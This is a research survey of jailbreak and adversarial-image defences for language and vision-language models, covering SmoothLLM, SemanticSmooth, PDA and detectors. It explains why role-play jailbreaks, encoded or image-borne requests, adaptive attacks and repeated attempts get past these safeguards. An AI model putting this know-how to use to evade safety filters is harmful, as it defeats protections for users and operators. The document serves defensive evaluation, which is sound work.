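The most direct test of these defences against fluent jailbreaks found no overall benefit. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records. They used 100 single-prompt jailbreaks, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. One is a long story in which plane-crash survivors with various kinds of expertise must give a remote village any information it asks for in return for food and shelter.

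For each defence, the researchers first wrote down the assumption it relies on about attacks and the results they would expect if fluent jailbreaks break that assumption. They then used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to label the replies, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

Three of the six defences take a vote over altered copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of characters replaced, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. Self-denoised smoothing hid 30% of the words in each of seven copies and had the model fill in the gaps. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

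| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Each of the other four models | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 0–4% | 15.17% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 0–1.5% | 16.00% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |

Under semantic smoothing, 192 of 1,200 jailbreak attempts succeeded, a rate 2.67 percentage points higher than with no defence. The responses to the altered copies of any one prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken. When every copy produces the same result, a vote cannot change the outcome, and a detector that relies on disagreement cannot flag the prompt.

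Pratap and colleagues had predicted this. A gibberish suffix is separate from the harmful request, so a rewrite can remove the suffix and keep the request. In a role-play jailbreak, the attack is the meaning of the whole prompt. A faithful paraphrase keeps the story about the survivors intact, so it persuades the model for the same reasons. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase may occasionally help the attacker by putting the request in words that the model has not learned to refuse.

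SmoothLLM fails for a related reason. Its certificate assumes that the attack sits in a short suffix, where a few changed characters can break it. A role-play prompt has no such suffix, and a model can still understand the story despite a few typing errors.

The increase for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, is the largest in the audit's single-prompt tests. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typing errors make a harmful request look less like the ones Phi-4 learned to refuse, which could be enough to make a model comply if it was already close to doing so. They did not test this explanation. The increase is statistically significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.03), but the audit made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so it could be due to chance. The 2.67-point increase under semantic smoothing could also be due to chance. The audit is therefore better evidence that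 these defences failed to help than that they did harm.

Self-denoised smoothing is a partial exception. It halved the jailbreaks' success rate on Granite, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the rate on Phi-4 rose by 12 points. Hiding almost a third of the words may sometimes remove enough of a jailbreak's story to weaken it. More often, though, the model can probably fill in the missing words from those that remain, which restores the jailbreak.

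### How far the audit's result reaches

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so adding one could not raise their refusal rates. The evidence that voting does not help therefore comes almost entirely from Phi-4 and Granite. Voting failed even though the attackers were not trying to beat any particular defence, and a determined attacker would presumably do better. The researchers also did not measure how often the voting defences refused harmless requests.

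The audit describes its semantic smoothing only as seven rewrites that keep the meaning. If it left out the learned method of choosing rewrites, it tested a weaker version of the defence. In the original study, 44% of PAIR attacks on Vicuna succeeded with randomly chosen rewrites, compared with 20% with the learned method.

The attacks also differ. PAIR prompts are often a few sentences long, with one story element that a summary can drop. Many public jailbreaks, like the one about the survivors, repeat their instructions in several forms and spread them over a long text. This difference could explain why SemanticSmooth did well in 2024 and poorly in the audit, but nobody has tested both kinds of prompt on the same models with the same settings.

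The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. On single prompts, each of the other four models was safer with no defence than Phi-4 or Granite was with one. But these four models were less safe in longer conversations. When an attacker spread a harmful request over four turns, they complied in 5% to 76% of cases, even though a monitor checked the conversation after every turn.

### Attacks in code, symbols and pictures

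An attacker can also disguise a harmful request by putting it in a form that safety checks do not recognise. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such attacks on two vision-language models. Five disguised the text, for example as set theory, computer code or Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits). The other six put the request in an image.

A harmful request counted as broken if any of the 11 attacks succeeded, since a real attacker can keep trying. The table shows the share of the 100 requests that were broken. ECSO, a competing defence, turns the image into text so that the model's safety training for text can take effect.

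| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 94% |
| ECSO | 86% | 95% |
| SemanticSmooth | 81% | 83% |

SemanticSmooth did better than ECSO on both models, but it still left more than four in five requests open to at least one attack. The margin of error for each figure is eight to ten points, so the eight-point improvement on Qwen is uncertain.

With SemanticSmooth on Qwen, the separate attacks had an average success rate of only 23.5%, but an attacker who could try all 11 had a combined success rate of 81%, because different attacks broke different requests. Doubling the number of rewrites from five to ten lowered the average to 22.0% but raised the combined rate to 83%. A defender who looked only at the average would have concluded that the extra rewrites helped.

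In the six image attacks, the prompt's text is a harmless placeholder, so rewording it leaves the harmful request unchanged. A faithful rewrite of the disguised text may preserve the disguise.

SemanticSmooth was more useful when combined with another defence that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built. That defence has the model copy out any text in the image and restate the request plainly, then passes both versions to a safety classifier. With the best classifier, attacks still succeeded on 43% of requests to Qwen. Adding SemanticSmooth lowered this to 30%, because the two defences tended to miss different attacks. The researchers tested the combination with only one classifier and one model, and it refused 84% of harmless requests.

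### Harmless requests and running costs

SmoothLLM spoils harmless requests mostly by answering damaged versions of them, rather than by refusing them. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it roughly halved the share of instructions that Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 followed, and lowered GPT-3.5's from 63.2% to 44.0%. If a user asks for a reply in lower case and random characters replace part of the word "lower", the model may not follow the instruction. Lighter damage has a smaller effect. When Robey and colleagues altered 5% of characters, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell by about six points.

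They also tried a variant that answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that it followed instructions as well as the undefended model and resisted attacks about as well as the standard version. Taken literally, this rule would undo the defence, because when a suffix fails on the altered copies, the vote finds no jailbreak and the model answers the original prompt with the suffix intact. The version they ran presumably treated refusals differently. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by refusing when at least half of the copies produce a refusal and answering the original question otherwise.

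It is less clear how often SemanticSmooth makes a model refuse harmless requests. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues added it to their own defence, the share of harmless requests refused did not change, but their defence already refused most of them, which left little room for an increase. Defences that ask the model directly whether a prompt is harmful can refuse too much with some models. In Ji and colleagues' tests, two such defences wrongly flagged 21–27% of ordinary instructions with Llama 2 but only 2–4% with GPT-3.5.

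SmoothLLM with ten copies needs ten replies instead of one. SemanticSmooth needs another ten calls to write the new versions, and both defences need ten more calls if a model judges the replies. Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for an undefended reply, 7.7 seconds for their defence with ten copies, and 1.6 seconds with two. With two copies, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was still at most 1%, compared with 49.4% for the undefended model. They tested the two-copy setting only against GCG, the kind of attack that a single altered copy is most likely to break.

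## Can rewording the question protect against a manipulated image?

Rewording the question can correct many of the errors that a manipulated image causes, at least when the attacker targeted one particular wording. The strongest results come from PDA, a defence by Xu and colleagues that combines paraphrasing, decomposition and voting. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model, PDA raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4% on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs. But the attack was much weaker than those other researchers have used on the same model, and on a second question set part of the gain was unrelated to attacks.

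### Why a different question might help

An attacker who alters only the pixels leaves the user's question unchanged. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), runs the model on a picture and a question, calculates which small pixel changes would push the answer furthest from the right one, makes those changes and repeats. Because PGD selects changes to spoil the answer to that one question, the model may still answer other questions correctly.

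In one example from *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) altered a picture of two sheep so that it matched the text "a photo of a sheep" as poorly as possible. LLaVA then got questions about the sheep wrong, but still correctly answered questions about other things in the picture.

Attacks of this kind cut the accuracy of LLaVA's image encoder at recognising the main object in VQAv2 pictures from 89% to 31%, but LLaVA's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell only from 78% to 64%. Accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "what", which often ask about the main object, and least on those beginning with "is", "has" or "can". Some of the answers that stayed correct may be guesses. For example, when asked why a cow was lying down, LLaVA answered "resting", which it could have said without seeing the picture.

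LLaVA's image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers before the language model combines them with the question, so every rewording draws on the same numbers. Rewording can therefore help only if the attack has left the evidence for the correct answer in those numbers and the model failed to use it when asked the original question.

Xu and colleagues expect a manipulated image to retain the information needed to answer simple questions about shape, colour or position, because these questions depend on coarse features and small pixel changes mostly disturb fine detail. They also borrow from randomised smoothing the idea that a small change may be enough to restore the right answer. PDA makes this change to the text.

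### PDA step by step

A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, writes PDA's five rewordings. It replaces words and short phrases with synonyms but keeps names, quantities and negations. It then splits each rewording into three smaller questions. The vision-language model answers all 15, and the separate language model turns each set of three answers into one vote.

In the jeans and T-shirt example, PDA replaced the single judgement about prominence with checks on what stands out, which region it fills and what type of garment it is. In an invented case, the model might respond to one rewording by saying that the largest garment has sleeves and covers the chest, and that little of the legs is visible. The helper would conclude "T-shirt", even if the model still answered "jeans" to the direct question. If four of the five rewordings lead to "T-shirt", that answer wins the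 vote.

Three cheaper variants leave out the smaller questions:

- **PDA-RJV** (reason, judge, vote) has the vision-language model answer each rewording and give a short reason. The helper judges each answer separately, and a vote decides.
- **PDA-RDA** (reason, direct, aggregate) has the helper read all five answers and reasons together and give one final answer.
- **PDA-PV** (paraphrase, vote) simply counts the answers to five logically equivalent questions, such as the choice between lower and upper body wear.

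PDA-PV keeps the options in the same order. A model that favours whichever option comes first would therefore favour it in all five versions, and the vote would not correct this.

The next table shows how long each version takes and how accurate it is on attacked images. ImageNet-D is a set of computer-generated pictures of objects against odd backgrounds or in odd materials. Its makers selected the pictures because several models had failed to recognise the objects in them. The accuracy figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the times are for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B.

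| Version | Calls to the vision-language model | Calls to the helper | Seconds per image | VQAv2 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 47.2% | 26.8% |
| PDA-PV | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| PDA-RDA | 5 | 2 | 6.0 | 61.2% | 45.8% |
| PDA-RJV | 5 | 6 | 10.5 | 65.2% | 49.0% |
| Full PDA | 15 | 22 | 15.5 | 75.4% | 57.0% |

The accuracy figures for full PDA come from the main experiment, in which the undefended model scored slightly lower (44.5% and 24.8%). PDA-PV makes five calls to the vision-language model but takes only a second longer than one call, so the calls presumably ran at the same time. On ImageNet-D, PDA-PV is as accurate as full PDA and takes about a third of the time.

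### How PDA compares with other defences

Xu and colleagues tested several other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B against the same attack, at a budget of 2/255. A dash means they did not report a figure.

| Defence | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| SmoothLLM (block replacement) | 86.4% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.1% |
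| SemanticSmooth (paraphrase) | 85.0% | 45.2% | 63.8% | 27.6% |
| SemanticSmooth (summary) | 84.6% | 45.6% | 61.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-consistency | – | 49% | – | 32% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | – | 51% | – | 53% |
| JPEG compression | – | 68% | – | 51% |
| Random image changes | – | 70% | – | 55% |
| TeCoA encoder | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE encoder | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
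| PDA with random image changes | – | 80% | – | 67% |

SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, which take a vote over the responses to altered copies of a prompt, barely helped. Both are meant to defend against tampered text, and here the text was intact.

JPEG compression did far better. This common way of shrinking image files discards fine detail, including much of what the attacker added. On VQAv2, it achieved about three quarters of PDA's gain with no extra model calls. Adding PDA raised accuracy further, from 68% to 77%, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

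TeCoA and FARE are replacement image encoders, trained on attacked images. FARE's training minimises the largest change that a small alteration of the pixels can cause in the encoder's output. TeCoA lowered accuracy on clean VQAv2 images by 7.5 points and FARE lowered it by 3.4, while PDA did not lower it. But under attack on ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5-13B, PDA scored 56.6%, behind TeCoA (61.1%) and FARE (62.5%).

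PDA also did little for image captions. The attack lowered a caption-quality score from 0.858 to 0.753, and PDA raised it only to 0.774, compared with 0.806 for FARE. One likely reason is that the smaller questions for this task come from the model's own captions. If the attack has made the model describe a cat as a dog, the questions will be about a dog. The attack can therefore affect the questions even though PDA keeps the image away from the question writer, which is its main protection for them. The helper also has instructions to leave the caption alone unless the answers clearly contradict it.

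### Other models and more rewordings

Only LLaVA shows the large gain on VQAv2. The table lists the accuracy of four models on attacked images, first for VQAv2 and then for ImageNet-D.

| Model | No defence | PDA-RJV | PDA-RDA | PDA-PV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% / 26.8% | 65.2% / 49.0% | 61.2% / 45.8% | 58.4% / 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 59.0% / 46.4% | 63.8% / 53.4% | 63.4% / 51.8% | 61.6% / 70.2% |
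| InternVL3 | 69.6% / 25.8% | 76.0% / 39.4% | 72.4% / 34.0% | 72.2% / 31.4% |
| Ovis2 | 88.0% / 39.6% | 87.4% / 53.2% | 89.8% / 48.4% | 89.2% / 56.4% |

On VQAv2, the best variant added 18 points for LLaVA but only two to six for the other models. Ovis2 still scored 88% under attack, so the defence probably had little damage to repair.

A poor helper can do more harm than the attack. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the helper, the defence lowered Ovis2's score from 88.0% to 61.2% and InternVL3's from 69.6% to 58.4%. All four models scored between 58% and 61.2% with the defence, although their scores without it ranged from 47% to 88%. The helper's mistakes seem to have determined the result, rather than the vision-language model or the attack.

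More rewordings brought no clear benefit. With PDA-RJV on ImageNet-D, LLaVA scored 49.2% with three rewordings, 53.2% with five, 53.0% with seven and 52.2% with nine. With PDA-RDA, it did best with three. Xu and colleagues suggest that extra rewordings are of lower quality and make the helper's prompt too long. Prompt length cannot explain the PDA-RJV results, because the helper judges each answer separately in that method. The answers may repeat one another's errors, which limits how much voting can help.

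Small differences between these results mean little, because two of the paper's tables give different figures, 49.0% and 53.2%, for what appears to be the same test of LLaVA with PDA-RJV and five rewordings.

### Commercial models and weaker attacks

Xu and colleagues also tested three commercial models on images they had altered to mislead LLaVA. On VQAv2, PDA raised accuracy from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. On ImageNet-D, it added five to nine points.

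The paper does not give the three models' accuracy on the unaltered images, so the attack may have had little effect on the models. The ImageNet-D gains are smaller than the 13 points that PDA added for LLaVA with no attack. On VQAv2, some of the gain could come from formatting. The test compares answers with short human ones, and PDA's helper has to reply with a number, "yes", "no" or a few words without articles. A chatbot's own phrasing might lose marks even when its answer is correct.

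Three other attacks did not use the target model's internals. Under these attacks, accuracy on ImageNet-D was 56–61% without a defence, close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's 62.5% on clean images, and 61–64% with PDA. The PDA result is strangely low, given that PDA scores 75.8% on clean images. If these tests used the same model, the attacks lowered accuracy by two to seven points without PDA and by 12 to 15 points with it.

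### What causes the gain?

On VQAv2, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 31 points on attacked images and by one point on clean ones, so nearly all of the gain on attacked images came from countering the attack. On ImageNet-D, it raised the same model's accuracy by 32 points on attacked images and 13 on clean ones, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's by 25 and 15. If PDA corrects ordinary mistakes about as often on attacked images as on clean ones, those corrections account for about two fifths of the smaller model's gain on attacked ImageNet-D images and three fifths of the larger model's.

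The same problem affected an earlier method by Cui and colleagues. They replaced "What is the main object?" with 20 questions, each describing one type of object and asking whether it was present, and took the answer with the highest confidence. LLaVA's accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs rose from 10% to 59%. But on clean photographs it rose from 28% to 91%, so the new task was much easier with or without an attack. A fairer measure is the share of its accuracy on clean photographs that LLaVA kept under attack, which rose from 37% to 65%. PDA still does well by this measure on ImageNet-D, where the share rose from 40% to 75% for the smaller LLaVA.

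However, ImageNet-D questions have only two options. *ImageNet-D* (2024), which introduced the set, explains that vision-language models choose between the true category and the wrong category that CLIP, the type of image encoder used in LLaVA, rates most highly. PDA's T-shirt example has the same format. Random guessing would score 50%. The undefended model scored 24.8%, so the attack was steering it towards the wrong option, and PDA's 57.0% is only seven points above chance. A defence that made the model ignore the picture would have achieved 25 points of PDA's 32-point gain. JPEG compression, random image changes and both special encoders also scored between 51% and 57%.

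The choice of options may explain why accuracy also rose on unmanipulated images. The wrong option is a name that CLIP tends to confuse with the right one, even without an attack. PDA's smaller questions avoid specific nouns, and PDA-PV often replaces the names with descriptions, so both may avoid this confusion.

Ordinary paraphrasing probably contributes little. SemanticSmooth's vote over ten paraphrases gained less than one point on attacked VQAv2 questions and three on ImageNet-D. PDA-PV also uses a plain vote, over only five versions, but gained 11 and 30 points. The difference is that its versions change the original question more. If a paraphrase replaces "prominent" with "noticeable", the model still has to compare jeans with a T-shirt. Asking about the leg area and the chest area instead requires a different comparison, which the attack may not have affected.

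Splitting the question seems to help on VQAv2, where full PDA scored ten points higher than PDA-RJV. But full PDA also makes three times as many calls to the vision-language model and over three times as many to the helper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting.

Extra text can also raise accuracy by revealing the answer. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues added a description of the correct object to the prompt. One model, BLIP-2, scored 98.4% on strongly attacked images, slightly more than on clean ones, probably because it was taking the answer from the description. PDA's helper does not have the answer, but its questions could make some answers easier to guess. Testing PDA with blank pictures, like the grey X-rays that Sadanandan and Behzadan used, would show how much its accuracy depends on the image, but Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

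PDA also does not determine whether anybody has tampered with the image. It only returns the most common answer. Because it also corrects mistakes on clean ImageNet-D pictures, disagreement among its five answers would not in itself be evidence of an attack.

### How strong was the attack?

Other researchers' attacks have lowered the same model's accuracy much further. *Robust CLIP* (2024), the paper that introduced FARE, reports that an attack with the same 2/255 budget lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5% to 2.9%, and that a budget of 4/255 lowered it to zero. In PDA's tests, the undefended model still scored 44.5% at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255.

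The *Robust CLIP* attack is more persistent. It runs 100 steps against each of several acceptable answers, so that the model cannot switch from one right answer to another. It then attacks the images on which it failed again, using higher numerical precision. PDA also seems to have used easier questions or more lenient scoring, since the undefended model scored 86% on clean images, but this is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 44.5%.

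The special encoders' scores depend heavily on the strength of the attack. In PDA's comparison, FARE and TeCoA scored about 70% and 69% on attacked VQAv2 questions, but they scored 34–41%, depending on the version, under the stronger attack with the same budget. PDA might lose as much or more, but nobody seems to have tested it under that attack.

Xu and colleagues did try attacks designed for PDA. An image that works against one wording may fail on others, so these attacks search for the alteration *δ* that maximises the average error over many random rewordings *p* and splits *d*:

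max over *δ* of E_{*p*,*d*}[*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *p*, *d*), *y*)]

where *x* is the image, *y* the right answer, *f* the defended model and *L* a measure of how wrong its reply is. One version averages over rewordings only, one over splits only and one over both.

| Attack | VQAv2, no defence | VQAv2, PDA | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 45% | 75% | 25% | 57% |
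| Average over rewordings | 41% | 72% | 20% | 53% |
| Average over splits | 40% | 70% | 23% | 55% |
| Average over both | 42% | 74% | 21% | 54% |

PDA kept most of its advantage, but the results suggest that these attacks did not find the worst case. Averaging over both rewordings and splits matches what PDA does, so it should be the most damaging attack, but it was the weakest of the three on VQAv2. An attacker who can average over both could always reuse the images found by averaging over splits alone, so PDA's accuracy against the best possible attack can be no higher than 70%, and may be far lower. The differences between the attacks could be due to chance, but even then the joint attack's extra work achieved nothing, which also suggests a weak search.

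The other sign comes from the undefended model, whose accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 40–42% on the images designed to beat PDA, compared with 45% under the ordinary attack. An attack aimed directly at the undefended model should lower its accuracy at least as much as one aimed at something else, so the ordinary attack was evidently weaker than it could have been.

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that images altered to mislead a model on one prompt often don't mislead it on others, but that an attacker can also make images that mislead it across many prompts.

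### An independent test of changing the text

The closest thing to an independent check on PDA is *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), which tested simpler changes to the prompt, such as adding a warning that the image might be manipulated or placing a random sentence before the question. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had found in 2024 that such changes made models more robust. Under a stronger attack, similar to the one in *Robust CLIP*, Malik and colleagues found only marginal gains for LLaVA with its ordinary encoder.

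This shows that a text-based defence can appear to work until somebody tries a better attack. PDA could still work, because none of these changes makes the model look for different evidence.

The same changes helped more when LLaVA had an encoder trained to withstand attacks. This fits the limit described earlier, since a robust encoder preserves more evidence for the model to use when answering the question. PDA might also work better with such an encoder, but Xu and colleagues tested it only with ordinary ones.

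Changing the image worked better than rewording the question. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to the picture, LLaVA's accuracy rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. The noise is added before the encoder processes the picture, so it can correct the encoder's output, which is the same for every rewording. The similarity between that output for an attacked picture and for the clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The gain held against an attack that averaged over random noise, but not against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

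Some encoders also resist attack better than those in PDA's comparison. Under the stronger attack, at a budget of 8/255, LLaVA with FARE averaged 14.2% accuracy over four sets of image questions. With an encoder trained from the start on attacked images and their captions, the average was 25.9%, and further training of the language model on attacked images raised it to 30.2%. This last system scored 49.4% on clean images, compared with 54.6% for the ordinary encoder, so it still lost more than a third of its accuracy under attack.

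### Rival ways of varying the input

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) divides defences into those that change the model's training, those that adjust the model during use, and those that leave the model unchanged and alter the attacked input or its features. PDA also leaves the model unchanged, but it alters the question, which the attacker did not touch.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026), a newer defence, keeps the question fixed and varies the image. It makes ten altered copies by cropping, blurring, compressing or hiding some of the pixels, and checks whether the encoder's output stays about the same. If it does, the model answers as usual. If not, the model answers for the original and all ten copies, and VALD compares the replies using a method borrowed from JailGuard. The image can still pass at this stage. If it fails this check too, a larger language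 model merges the replies, keeping only the details that recur.

Kadvil and colleagues set the first threshold so that 95% of clean images pass. An average clean image therefore needs about 1.5 answers from the vision-language model (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 11), compared with 15 for full PDA. False alarms also matter less than they do for JailGuard, because a flagged image requires extra computation but the user still gets an answer. But the threshold depends only on clean images, so it does not limit how many attacked images pass. The first check also requires access to the encoder, which users of commercial models do not have.

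Two detectors vary the text instead, and both use measurements from inside the model. *PIP* (2024) gives the model an irrelevant yes-or-no question about the image and records its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes. A simple classifier could use these attention patterns to tell attacked images from clean ones, whatever the model answered.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents the other detector, which works on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text but does not write answers. The detector compares each picture with a fixed set of general descriptions unrelated to the user's question. An attack on the label "ship" may leave a believable score for some other label but disturb the scores for dozens of unrelated descriptions. The detector summarises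 the whole pattern of scores, including whether similar descriptions get similar scores and how far the scores are from those of clean images. A small trained network then uses this summary to classify the picture as suspicious or not.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the detector works well on the kinds of attack used in training and somewhat less well on others. Because the descriptions never change, nobody has to write or check new rewordings for each question. However, the detector must be trained on attacked examples, and it can flag a picture but cannot recover the right answer.

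## Do these defences hold against an attacker who expects them?

Defences based on disagreement have mostly failed against attackers who planned for them. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, because few researchers have tested rewording defences against such attackers.

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks overstates its protection, because the attacker built each altered image or prompt to beat one wording of a question, while the defence tries several. An attacker who knows about the defence looks for an input that produces the same wrong answer across all the wordings it might use. If the search succeeds, a vote returns that wrong answer and a check for disagreement finds none.

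Suppose a question has two possible answers, the defence asks five rewordings, and an attack has the same independent chance of beating each one.

| Chance of beating one rewording | Vote is wrong | The five answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 23% |

The strongest of the three attacks almost always wins the vote, and it is also by far the hardest to detect.

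### Feature squeezing

An early detector for image classifiers had this weakness. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compared a classifier's output for an image with its output for simplified copies, such as one with fewer colours or one with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbours. They expected the simplification to remove an attacker's small changes but leave the object recognisable.

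The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of label probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives "ship" 0.9 and "plane" 0.1 for the original, but 0.2 and 0.8 for a copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector flags the image if any copy's score passes a threshold.

Against 11 attack methods used without knowledge of the defence, it caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and 86% on larger ones (ImageNet). It wrongly flagged 4%, 5% and 8% of the clean images in these sets, respectively.

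In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested an earlier version with informed attacks, which succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 photograph tested. On CIFAR-10, the average disagreement score was lower for attacked images (0.168) than for clean ones (0.225), so a lower threshold would probably have flagged more clean images than attacked ones.

Xu, Evans and Qi repeated the test on digits with a much stricter threshold, and the attack's success rate fell to 68%. When they also varied the simplification at random, it fell to 17%, but an attack that allowed for three versions of the simplification raised it to 46.5%. They point out that many of the resulting pictures were unrecognisable. With a limit on how far each pixel could change, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against the detector without randomness. However, they seem to have trimmed finished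 images to fit the limit instead of searching within it, so a better search might have succeeded more often. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger versions of existing attacks could beat the combined detector with little visible change.

Combining several weak detectors also added little protection. When He and colleagues combined three others, the average change an attacker had to make to an image grew from 0.11 to 0.18, measured as a distance between images. That change was still too small to see. Images made to fool one of the three detectors also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

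Other defences for image classifiers have a similar history. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found that several missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had disrupted the signals an attack uses to search for harmful changes, but those changes still existed.

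Designers then began to test their own defences with informed attacks, but these tests often missed weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. They conclude that nobody can automate these tests, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

### Averaging over random choices

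A defence that picks new rewordings each time may resist an altered image on one run and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it works. Expectation over transformation, which Xu and colleagues used in their attacks on PDA, accounts for this by averaging the model's loss (how wrong it is) over the defence's random choices.

This example uses two invented pictures and a question with two possible answers. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The model answers wrongly when the loss is above 0.69, because p is then below 0.5.

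| Altered picture | Loss, original wording | Loss, each of four rewordings | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

A vote over all five wordings gets A right by four to one but gets B wrong unanimously. A tester who used only the original wording would instead think A was more dangerous.

A search for the highest average loss can also miss the images that do the most harm to a vote. If A's loss on the original wording were 6 instead of 3, its average would be 1.28, higher than B's, but the vote on A would still be correct.

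### What a strong detection claim implies

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting a manipulated image is closely linked to working out what it originally showed. A detector that is robust to changes of size *ε* can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size *ε*/2, with no more errors.

A detector, in this sense, either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within distance *ε*, either gives the right label or rejects it. The classifier works in two steps:

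1. Run the detector on the image, and return the label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most *ε*/2. The search in step 2 must find an accepted image, because the clean one is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 from the attacked image, and so at most *ε* from the clean one. Within that distance, the detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts, so the image found is labelled correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

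The search is too slow to be practical. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move up or down by as much as four steps, there are up to 9^3072 images to check. But the classifier can help test whether a detector's results are plausible, because those results imply a classifier that can be compared with the best ones known.

For example, one detector for CIFAR-10 had 5% ordinary errors, 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms at a distance of 4. Together these affect at most 44% of images, so the detector would be robust on at least 56%. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2, where the best result Tramèr knew of was 10%. Feature squeezing's results on ImageNet imply a classifier with at least 67% accuracy under attack, while the best known result was 54%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors in the survey implied a classifier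 far better than any known.

Either these detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough or their tests were too weak. Tramèr considers the second more likely, since most designers had used only fixed attacks. His argument isn't conclusive, because classifiers might be more robust if they could use unlimited computing power when they run, but he cites evidence that robustness is limited mainly by a lack of training data. He also treats results against fixed attacks as claims about every possible attack, though some designers may not have meant them that way.

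The theorem holds for any distance metric, so it covers a detector that rewords a question to check for altered pixels. It is much less useful for fluent jailbreaks, because they need not be small changes to a harmless prompt. The theorem also does not rule out a detector that catches attackers who do not try to evade it.

### What happens when an attacker can try again

A defence that stops most single attempts may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops each attempt independently with probability *s*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *s*^*n*.

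| Chance of stopping one attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

A defence that stops 95% of attempts therefore has a 0.92 probability of failing at least once in 50.

Attempts are often not independent. If neither the model nor the defence uses randomness, sending the same prompt 50 times gives the same result 50 times. Some harmful requests also get past a defence more easily than others. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts for half of all requests and 90.1% for the other half. The average is still 95%, but at least one of 50 attempts succeeds for only about 52% of requests.

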